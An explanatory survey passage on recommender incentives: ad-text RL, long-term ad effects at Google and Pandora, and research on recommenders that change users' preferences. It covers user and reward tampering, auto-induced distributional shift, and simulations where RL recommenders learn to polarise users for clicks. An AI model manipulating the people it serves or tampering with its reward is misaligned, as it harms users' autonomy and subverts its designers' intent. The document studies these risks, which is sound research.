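Reinforcement learning can also change the ads themselves. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their Facebook ad text, which they can use, edit or ignore. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the language model behind this tool to write text that people click.

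They began with old ads for which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture and audience. Each comparison yielded a pair, with the text that got the higher click rate marked as the better one. From these pairs they trained a reward model to score any ad text. The language model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then wrote new texts and learned to raise

score − β × drift − α × length

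Drift is how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the length penalty counters its tendency to write long ads. Advertisers usually care more about purchases than clicks, but the researchers used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

In the live test, which ran for ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to the new model, AdLlama, or to an earlier model that imitated well-written examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.03) and created 18.5% more versions of their ads. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is decent, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the gain may come from the number of versions, because Meta's delivery system favours whichever version performs best and had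 more to choose from with AdLlama.

The experiment can't show how the new ads affect the people who read them. Meta divided advertisers, not readers, into groups, so the same person could see ads from both groups. If more persuasive ads led readers to trust ads less, clicks would fall for both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

### What ads cost in later behaviour

In the invented example, the extra ad affected only the current session. Suppose the company also loses one future session for every twenty times the recommender shows the ad, and that a future session is worth the same 20 + 10λ. The expected loss doubles to 2 + λ, which exceeds the gain of λ whatever the weight. Showing an ad that looked profitable within the session would then be a mistake for any company that gives engagement some weight. A company that cared only about money would break even, because the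 ad earns 1 cent and costs 1 cent of later revenue.

To find out whether real ads do such harm, Hohnhold and colleagues at Google had to separate two effects. Adding ads to a page immediately changes how many clicks it gets. Over time, users may also learn to ignore ads, which the researchers call *ads blindness*, or to pay more attention to them. The researchers isolated this learning by showing two groups of users different ads for months and then showing both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicks during this last period had to come from what the groups had seen earlier.

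This design gives no results until the months are over, so the researchers added a group whose members changed every day. Each person in it saw the experimental ads for one day and the ordinary ads the rest of the time. By comparing this group with people who had seen the experimental ads throughout, the researchers could measure the learning as it happened. In ten experiments with different ad loads and ranking methods, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level.

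*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that whether people became more or less likely to click on ads depended on how relevant the ads they had already seen were and how good the linked pages were. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to take long-term effects into account. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and the paper reports that this was good for both users and the business. The paper doesn't give revenue figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the business effect was.

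Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *User Response in Ad Auctions*, modelled the finding as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the user's general willingness to click on ads, the action is the set of auction rules, and the reward is revenue. The ads the user sees change their willingness to click in the next round. They proved that the best policy is a standard revenue-maximising auction with a correction for each ad's effect on future revenue.

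Suppose a user has a 4% chance of clicking on any ad shown. A misleading ad pays $1.00 per click and an honest one pays $0.80, so the company earns an average of 4 cents from showing the misleading ad and 3.2 cents from showing the honest one. If the misleading ad lowers the user's future value to the company by 1.5 cents and the honest ad raises it by 0.5 cents, the totals are 2.5 and 3.7 cents, so the honest ad is worth more. Counting future value can even favour an ad that reduces today's revenue, if seeing it makes the user more willing to click later. This result is a theorem about a model, and it assumes that the company can estimate how each ad changes the user.

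### The Pandora experiment

Google measured clicks on ads, while Pandora measured whether people kept using the service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora varied the number of audio ads for nine groups of about 1.8 million listeners each, while a control group of 18 million received the usual number. Across the nine groups, the average ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

Goli and colleagues found that each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.08% in the final month of their experiment. In that month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a test of a month or two would have found only about a third of it.

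Most of the loss came from people not opening the app. Shorter listening on active days accounted for about 18% of it, fewer active days for 42%, and people who stopped listening altogether for 40%. A reward limited to one session, such as those in DEAR, RAM and Cross DQN, would therefore leave out most of the loss. How Pandora grouped its ads made little difference, though listeners came back on slightly more days when breaks were shorter and more frequent.

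Even the full long-run effect, a 2% drop in listening hours, was small compared with the increase in ads. For the control group, one more ad per hour meant 28% more ads for each hour of listening. The total number of ads played would still rise by about 25%, so a higher ad load would have brought in more advertising money unless the price of an ad fell sharply. That differs from Google's experience, but the experiments measured different effects. Pandora measured listening hours, which would not show whether people kept the music on but stopped paying attention to the ads, the kind of change that Google measured. Ads can also be useful to people searching for a product, and Goli and colleagues cite research in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent.

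The experiment also shows that ordinary logs can exaggerate how much ads reduce listening. When the researchers compared changes in ad load with changes in listening among control-group listeners over time, each extra ad per hour seemed to reduce listening by 6.6%. The experimental figure for listeners active at the start was 2.3%. A likely reason for the gap is that heavy listeners run out of eligible ads, so long listening also causes a low ad load. A simulator trained on logs could contain the same error, and a system trained on that simulator would then place too few ads. Meituan reduced this risk by collecting its data with a policy that deliberately tried different placements.

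### Would subscriptions produce better feeds?

Economists often treat ads as an exchange in which people give attention instead of money for a service. On this view, users of an ad-funded service give up more the longer they use it, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes that a user watches in a month | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Ad revenue at half a cent a minute | $6.00 | $10.50 |
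| Most that she would pay for a month | $8 | $5 |

An ad-funded company earns more from feed B, where the user spends more time, and a subscription-funded company earns more from feed A, which she values more. This is the best argument that advertising makes feeds worse, but it requires that the user spend more time on a feed she values less. If she valued feeds in proportion to the time she spent on them, both companies would choose B.

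The argument also depends on people paying for what they value. Someone with a strong habit might keep paying $8 a month for feed B but cancel feed A after a quiet two weeks. The subscription company would then choose B as well, because it earns nothing from a user who cancels. Subscriptions remove the direct payment for each extra minute, but a recommender rewarded for renewals could still learn to strengthen the habit, just as an ad-funded recommender rewarded for minutes could.

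Many services sell both ads and subscriptions, which gives them a further incentive to make the free version more annoying for the people most likely to subscribe. At Pandora, each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. Relying on the logs would again have been misleading, because in them more ads appeared to reduce subscriptions. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond to more ads by subscribing, while the younger group was more likely to leave.

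*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) uses data from an 18-month Pandora experiment with more than 7 million users. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict how different users would respond to more or fewer ads. They calculated that moving ads from some users to others could raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing advertising profits. If everyone got the same number of ads, winning as many subscribers would require an ad load more than 22% higher. The personalised policy would also reduce users' welfare by 2% on average, and the loss seems to be larger for people willing to pay more. These figures are predictions from experimental data, since the researchers didn't report a live test of the policy.

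Ad funding doesn't necessarily make a feed more harmful. It pays a company for time that users may not value, and the harm depends on how often that happens and how quickly users leave when it does. The Google and Pandora experiments didn't measure how much this affects what a feed shows, because they varied the ads and not the recommender's goal. A direct test would randomly assign users to a recommender trained for ad revenue or one trained for subscription renewals, then ask them what the service was worth to them. If people respond to a changed feed as slowly as Pandora's listeners responded to ads, the test would have to run for more than a year.

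## When does a recommender gain by changing what its users want?

A recommender can raise its reward by finding items that suit users' current interests, or by changing those interests so that users respond more often to the items it has. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew wide attention to the second possibility in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks can do better than showing users what they already like to click on. It can make users more predictable, and then show them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm will learn to push users towards extremes. He says social media feeds already do this, and names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

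### What the argument assumes

Russell reasons from what a click-maximising system would gain, not from observations of a real one. His conclusion follows only if five things are true:

- What a recommender shows people changes what they later click on.
- Some of these changes lead to more clicks.
- The system's training gives it credit for those later clicks.
- The system can discover which recommendations produce them.
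- The later clicks outweigh any that the system gives up in the meantime.

Preferences change with experience. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that newborn babies have nothing like adult preferences, and that culture and propaganda shape what people want. Clicks can also rise without any change in values, for instance when a user discovers a channel she would always have liked. The term *preference shift* covers both cases, because it means a change that exposure to a recommender causes in what a user tends to choose or value.

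Predictability matters less than Russell suggests, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but yields no reward. Extreme views raise the reward only if partisans click on the best item available to them more often than moderates do.

### A user with two possible interests

In an invented example, a user clicks on videos of type A with probability 0.4 and on videos of type B with probability 0.3. Each time the recommender shows her B, her probability of clicking on B rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.8. Showing her A changes neither probability, and the recommender earns one point per click.

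| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 each | 4.0 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 each | 6.5 |

B gets fewer expected clicks at first. After three showings, both types have an expected total of 1.2 clicks, and from then on B's total is higher.

With discounting, the result depends on γ. B starts 0.1 behind A, and each of its first five showings adds 0.1 to every later one. A lead of 0.1 that begins k steps from now is worth 0.1γᵏ/(1 − γ), and the initial deficit costs 0.1/(1 − γ). After cancelling the common factors, B wins if

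γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ > 1

which is true once γ exceeds about 0.51. This calculation lets the showings go on forever, but stopping after ten barely moves the threshold.

Showing B can be the better choice only because it changes the user. If it had no effect on her, B's probability would stay at 0.3 and A would be the better choice at every discount factor.

The expected clicks are the same whether B stands for cooking lessons or conspiracy theories, so the reward doesn't measure whether the change is good for her.

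### Which version of the user should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's evaluation of an action depends on her state of mind, which the system's actions can change. If we treat the click probabilities in the example as a measure of how much the user likes each type, we can score ten showings in three ways.

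| Whose interests count | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Hers before the first showing | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hers at the moment of each showing | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Hers once she likes B as much as she ever will | 4.0 | 8.0 |

A is better judged by her original interests. A recommender trained on clicks uses the middle row, because each click reflects the user's interests when she clicks.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every set of preferences that the person could come to have. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see them. The first showing loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist gives a positive total from the third showing on. That seems plainly wrong, but they point out that a different story with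 the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so the mathematics can't determine which version of Bob should count.

Russell raises the same difficulty when he asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a change against a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed under some reference policy. Somebody has to choose that baseline, because it can't be inferred from clicks, and the right choice may depend on the person's culture and stage of life.

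### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers use *causal influence diagrams* to look for incentives before anyone builds or trains a system. An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing can affect another. A square marks the agent's decision, a diamond marks the quantity it tries to maximise, and circles mark everything else. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, since some posts are more attractive than others, and also by a second route:

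posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

An *instrumental control incentive* exists when an agent can affect its reward by way of some variable, such as the user's opinions. To test for one, we keep the recommendations of the best policy but give the user the interests she would have had under a different decision. If the expected reward changes, there is an incentive to control her interests. (When several policies are equally good, the reward has to change for all of them.)

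In the two-type example without discounting, the best policy always shows B and gets 6.5 clicks. If the user saw the same ten videos but kept the interests she would have had after watching only A, she would click on B with probability 0.3 each time, for a total of 3.0 clicks. The drop from 6.5 to 3.0 shows that the recommender has an incentive to control her interest in B. At a discount factor of 0.3, the best policy always shows A, so her interest in B doesn't affect her clicks and the recommender has no incentive to control it.

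The diagram is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. "Allows" means the incentive exists for some choice of numbers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says that a diagram can rule out such goals but never establish them. A diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is.

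A policy could drastically change a user's opinions as a side effect, even without an incentive to do so. If those opinions had no influence on the reward, the diagram would contain no control incentive.

Even the negative conclusion depends on what the diagram leaves out. *Agent Incentives* includes a redesigned recommender that earns its reward from the clicks a separate model predicts, which removes the path to reward through the user's later opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that such models usually learn from past clicks, which already include the effects of earlier recommendations. The recommender's policy would then still depend on how people change in response to what they see. Everitt and Carey's group had warned in the earlier paper's text that the model must predict what the original user would click on, but the diagram doesn't show whether this requirement is met.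 An analyst can trust the diagram only if the rule that computes the reward doesn't depend on how users react to recommendations.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use these diagrams to define *user tampering*, in which a recommender changes a user's opinions or preferences as a means of increasing its later reward. In their diagram of a feed, a chain of arrows runs from the recommendation through the user's hidden interests, θ, to the reward.

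They give two definitions:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ, meaning that it is able to change the user's interests and that doing so would raise its expected reward.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

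With a discount factor of 0.9, tampering is learnable in the two-type example. A recommender that learns to show B exploits the opportunity to tamper, because the same training would have taught it to show A if B had no effect on the user. Another recommender with the same discount factor might never show B to the same person twice, so it would settle on A and not exploit the opportunity.

The second definition is better for finding out whether a policy relies on changing users than for judging whether it is harmful. Suppose that clickbait gets many clicks today but makes users distrust the feed. A far-sighted recommender avoids it for that reason. If clickbait had no effect on trust, the same training would have led the recommender to show it, so by the definition the recommender exploits user tampering. A myopic recommender would show clickbait in both cases, so it does not meet the definition,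 even though it damages users' trust.

### Why the reward function stays the same

Researchers had already studied a related problem called reward function tampering, in which an agent alters the function that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world where an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. A user corrects the settings if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change them itself. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will change the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both.

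A feed that makes its users more excitable to get more likes may look similar, and the same paper suggests that it would be tampering with its reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree because the formula that computes the reward stays the same. A click that earned one point before the user's interests changed still earns one point afterwards, but she is now more or less likely to click after a given recommendation. In MDP terms, the recommender has altered the hidden part of the transition probabilities, so they call this transition tampering.

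The classification depends partly on the model. Carroll's group treats a click as the user's evaluation of what she saw, so in their model a change in her interests is a change in the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans's description fits real platforms' software better, because engineers write the reward formula and users' opinions are not part of it.

The distinction matters because it determines which remedies could work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes several agent designs, and three of them need the same assumption:

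- An agent judges its plans by its current reward function, while taking into account that the function may change later.
- An agent tries to infer the reward its designers intended from the information that users provide.
- An agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy.

The designs assume that the hidden settings of the reward don't help predict how the environment will change. In a feed, the corresponding settings are the user's interests, which largely determine what she clicks on next. If her interests didn't affect her clicks, the recommender could learn nothing about her from those clicks, and there would be no point in personalising the feed.

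The remaining design doesn't need this assumption. It evaluates future outcomes with the current reward function and ignores possible changes to that function. A feed built this way would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's current interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this approach more promising but unsolved, because a user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

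### Changing the audience

The average user can also change because different people use the service. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learning system's input data that the system's own outputs cause. The term covers both changes in who uses a service and changes within a person. If a program that predicts car crashes is trained on summer data and then used in snow, its input data have shifted, but the program didn't cause the shift. If its warnings lead people to drive more carefully, the resulting shift is auto-induced, and it is beneficial.

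Suppose a news site has 50 enthusiasts, who click on 60% of recommendations, and 50 moderates, who click on 20%. It gives each user one recommendation a day.

| | Users | Expected clicks a day | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Half of the moderates leave | 75 | 35 | 47% |
| The moderates stay and click on a third of recommendations | 100 | 47 | 47% |

When moderates leave, the click rate rises as much as it does when they become more interested, even though nobody's interests have changed and the recommendations are no better. Someone who saw only the click rate couldn't tell the two cases apart. Total clicks, however, fall in the first case and rise in the second. A site therefore has a reason to drive moderates away if it rewards its recommender for clicks per visitor, but not if it rewards it for total clicks.

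Krueger and colleagues judge their recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, so Russell's point about predictability applies directly. Users who reliably ignore most articles can be as valuable to the recommender as users who reliably click on them, and an audience of one type of person is easier to predict than a mixed one.

### How selection favours shifts that no model planned

Krueger and colleagues describe a myopic recommender's incentive to change its users as *present* but *hidden*. It is present because changing users would improve the recommender's performance, and hidden because the recommender behaves as if the incentive did not exist. A process that chooses among myopic learners can still reveal it.

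Population-based training trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Suppose twenty myopic recommenders each serve their own group of users, all like the one in the two-type example. Most of them show A, but one, through random variation, shows B throughout the first ten rounds. If the company compares click rates in the tenth round, this copy's rate is 0.8 and the others' is 0.4, so the company duplicates it. This happens even though none of the copies planned ahead, because the company compared them after their users had changed.

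The same thing can happen even if selection takes place after every round. A copy that shows B now has probably shown it before, so its users are already more interested in B and the copy scores well. Krueger and colleagues found in toy environments that such selection can make myopic learners act as if they were planning ahead.

A live test of two versions of a recommender could have the same effect if each group of users keeps its version throughout and the company judges the versions by clicks at the end. Longer tests give interests more time to change. Pandora needed to test for a year or more to see the full effect of its ads, but a company that tested recommenders for that long would also be more likely to select one that changes its users in profitable ways.

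Repeated retraining can cause a shift even with a single version. A myopic recommender might show B twice just to learn more about it, which would raise the user's probability of clicking it to 0.5. If the next round of training updates the recommender's estimate to match, B becomes the best immediate choice. The recommender then keeps showing B, and her probability of clicking it rises to 0.8. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, this would count as exploiting user tampering, since the recommender would have stayed with A if showing B had no effect on her.

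### When the incentive has no effect

A perfect optimiser would act on an incentive to change its users, but real recommenders are far from perfect and may not. To discover the advantage of B, a system has to show it repeatedly to the same user, accept fewer clicks at first, and attribute the later increase in clicks to those earlier recommendations. A recommender can also get more clicks by finding something the user already likes. If the catalogue contains a type C that she would click on with probability 0.85 today, the recommender has nothing to gain from B. On a site with millions of videos, better matching may often be the easier way to get more clicks.

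A recommender's horizon may be too short for it to gain from changing what users want. X's published formula scores one post at a time, and YouTube's REINFORCE recommender credited videos with rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so neither would count the benefit of a change that takes weeks. The speed of the change also matters. If each showing of B raised the click probability by only 0.01, ten showings would yield 3.45 clicks, fewer than A's 4.0, and B would need 22 showings to overtake A.

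Slow changes also become worthwhile for the recommender when its horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple class of models in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward is higher in the second state, a recommender that maximizes total reward over a long enough period will always change the person. It gives up a fixed amount of reward to make the change, while the gain grows with every later step. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others, such as an incentive to show clickbait.

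A system that learns from logs also needs records of users whose interests changed. If earlier recommenders rarely showed B to anyone more than once, the log contains almost no users whose interest in B has grown, so the system has little evidence that such interest can grow. YouTube's training also leaves out part of the effect a new policy would have on the states users reach.

A clear rise in clicks can occur because a recommender has changed what a user wants or because it has learned what she already wanted, and the two are hard to distinguish from clicks alone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a system that underestimates a user's interest in a category shows her little of it, and so gets little information that could correct the mistake. If a temporary campaign then shows her more, the system learns from her responses and keeps recommending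 the category after the campaign ends, even though her interests may not have changed.

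## Do recommenders in simulation learn to change their users?

Several simulated recommenders have learned to change their users, in each case after researchers had written a rule that let recommendations do so. Russell's argument requires that recommendations change what people click on and that some of these changes bring more clicks. The designer of a simulation can make both true, then test whether the recommender learns to make the changes that bring more clicks. Researchers can also check the result in a way no platform can, by looking up every simulated user's interests at any moment.

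### Drift without planning

Users can change a great deal even when the recommender never looks ahead. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated one user and 100 items. The user's interest in an item is a number μ, which starts between −1 and 1, and her chance of clicking on it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 therefore means an even chance. The recommender shows five items at each step. A click changes her interest in the item by δ, and ignoring it changes her interest by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

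On average, each showing changes her interest by δ(2p − 1). When δ is positive, her interest rises if she clicks more than half the time and falls if she clicks less, so mild likes and dislikes both grow stronger. With δ at 0.01, about 275 showings raise her chance of clicking from 73% to 95%. When δ is negative, she tires of what she clicks on, and her interest tends to move back towards 0.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. One picked items at random, and two were standard bandits. A fourth was given the user's exact current interests and showed her the five items that interested her most. A fifth was given every item's δ and showed the five items with the highest values. All except the random one soon settled on a handful of items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to match. The recommender given δ changed her interests fastest, followed by the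 one given her interests and then the bandits. Random recommendations also changed them, but slowly.

The paper also describes the recommender that knew δ as maximising long-term clicks. That seems wrong for this simulation, because the recommender ignored whether the user liked the items, and some of her interests fell.

Interests generally drifted faster when the recommender had better knowledge of the user. The exception was that adding a little noise to the scores of the recommender with access to her interests sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find items with a high δ by chance. More noise slowed the drift. Adding new items at a steady rate stopped interests from running away under the bandits and the random recommender, but not under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge. Adding articles every day may not give a news site this protection, because the "items" in the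 model can also be categories, and a reader can see a thousand different articles about the same political party.

The drift comes from the rule for clicks. In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes interest μ by kμ + b. If k is positive, interest grows without limit unless it starts exactly at −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. The recommender can speed up or slow down unlimited growth, but whether it happens depends on the user.

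### Selection among myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training, which replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, makes myopic learners act for the future. In their simplest test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
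| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should ignore the next round and defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always defected. Adding population-based training to tune the learning rate often led agents in large populations to cooperate, and frequent selection made this more likely. The reward was the same throughout, so the change in behaviour came from the training procedure.

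Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action, sometimes failed the test without any selection. When the researchers set the discount factor to 0 and gave it a particular starting position and one artificial memory, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting position and memory, it always learned to defect.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*. They ran many copies of the environment in parallel and moved each learner to a different copy after every step. An agent that cooperates then gives up the half point, but the next agent to arrive gets the full point, so selection no longer favours cooperators. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without selection, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. For Q-learning, context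 swapping eliminated the failures.

The researchers then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Two rules governed the users:

- Showing a type of article to a type of user always raises that user type's interest in it.
- The more a user type likes the top article, the more often users of that type come back.

Twenty recommenders, each with its own copy of the audience, learned to predict which article a visitor would click on. Every ten steps, selection favoured the most accurate recommenders. Over 20 trials, recommenders under selection became accurate sooner than those without it. Their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

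More accurate recommenders might change people more regardless of how they became accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those under selection caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it. This supports the view that selection favoured changing the audience, though only among recommenders that already predicted well. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the initial audience was evenly mixed and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

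On the news site, context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under selection, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. The researchers suggest that the audiences became so different that the best recommendations for one were no longer the best for the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, all copies of the environment follow the same simple rules and differ only in the last move. Groups of real users would differ in many ways, so the news site is the more relevant test.

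### Polarising users to get more clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their recommender a long horizon from the start, with a discount factor of 0.999. In each episode, it recommends 30 political articles to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Its reward is one point per click. Its only inputs are the number of articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. The table gives each user's initial chance of clicking.

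| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

One further rule makes tampering possible. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't rise above 0.75. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users, but the rule doesn't apply to centrists. The rule is based on field research in which seeing opposing views on social media made some people more partisan.

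The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed a left-wing user centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed her political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed her mostly right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed her left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed the centrist user mostly centrist articles. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in training, and they appeared again each time the researchers retrained the recommender.

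Kasirzadeh and Evans don't state the average multiplier, but if it were 1.2, the strategy would increase total clicks. Showing four right-wing articles first would raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 0.40 to the cap of 0.75. Those four would get 0.4 clicks on average, and the 26 left-wing articles that followed would get 19.5, for a total of 19.9. Showing 30 left-wing articles and no right-wing ones would get 12.

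For comparison, the researchers wrote a crude recommender that picks sources at random for the first ten articles, then stays with the one that has the highest click rate. It earned a reward similar to the learner's. They conclude that policies that don't exploit tampering can do about as well, and that this makes it more worrying that the learner settles on the unsafe one.

The crude recommender also polarises people. About a third of its first ten articles come from the opposing side. With a multiplier of 1.2, three such articles would raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking from 0.40 to 0.69, and the remaining 20 articles would get about 14 clicks instead of 8. The recommender would follow the same rule if users couldn't change, so it doesn't exploit tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, but its reward still depends partly on the change in users. A better comparison would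 be a recommender that works out which side a user is on without showing her the other side's articles.

### A similar world with a different result

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by this experiment, also simulates a political feed in which opposing articles can push users away. Each user's belief and each article's slant are numbers from −1 (left) to 1 (right). An article less than 1 away from a user's belief pulls the belief towards it, and one further away pushes the belief in the opposite direction. Users who get too many articles they don't click on may leave.

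Sparr trained three recommenders. One earned a point for any click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and one only for clicks on moderate or centrist articles. He tested these recommenders, random recommendations, and a simple rule on 1,000 simulated users. The rule samples different articles for 25 steps and then repeats the most popular kind.

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
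|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme articles | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

The recommender rewarded for extreme clicks drove most users' beliefs towards −0.8 or 0.8. It often began with mild articles and moved on to extreme ones once users were more engaged, which in this model makes their beliefs easier to shift. Nearly half of the centrists left before it could move them. The recommender rewarded for moderate clicks pulled users towards the middle.

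Sparr argues that lower click rates and higher losses of users give companies a strong reason not to do this. But the polarising recommender's click rate was one percentage point lower than that of the recommender rewarded for any click, and the share of users it lost was three points higher. A company or government with a political aim might accept those losses.

The recommender rewarded for any click changed beliefs relatively little. It gathered users around two moderate positions, and fewer of them ended up with extreme views. It never learned to show people opposing articles to make them more partisan, even though the simulation included the same kind of backlash as Kasirzadeh and Evans's. The likely reason is that in Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on how close an article is to the user's belief, so a moderate is as likely to click on a well-matched article as an extremist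 is. Polarising users therefore brings no extra clicks, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model it can nearly double a partisan's click rate.

Both models assume that recommendations can polarise people, but they differ in whether polarised people click more. The case against click-maximising feeds therefore depends on whether partisans actually click more, which neither simulation measured.

### Measuring and penalising preference shifts

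Before releasing a new recommender, a company could in principle estimate how it would change people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this and tested it on simulated users.

In their simulation, a preference is a direction, like a compass bearing, and a user values an item more the closer it is to her preference. All users start near 130 degrees and gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

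The researchers judged a recommender by comparing its effects with two *safe shifts*, ways for preferences to develop that they considered fairly harmless. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, which they call the natural shift, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations. A recommender scores well if the items users chose would also have suited the preferences they would have had under the safe shifts. The penalised version of training maximises the sum of engagement and both safe-shift scores, weighted equally.

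| Value of the chosen items | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic, penalised | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined measure | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by drawing users towards one region of preference space. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

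With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender had by far the highest combined score. This is expected, because it was the only far-sighted recommender trained on that score. The result shows that the training worked, but not that the score captures what is good for people. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, to below that of the unpenalised myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

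These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a company could not observe in real users. The researchers therefore also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to infer preferences from the items that users saw and chose, and used it to simulate how users would respond to new recommenders. They trained far-sighted recommenders entirely on these simulated responses. On the combined measure, calculated from true preferences, the recommender trained with the penalty scored 15.52 and the one trained without it scored 3.36.

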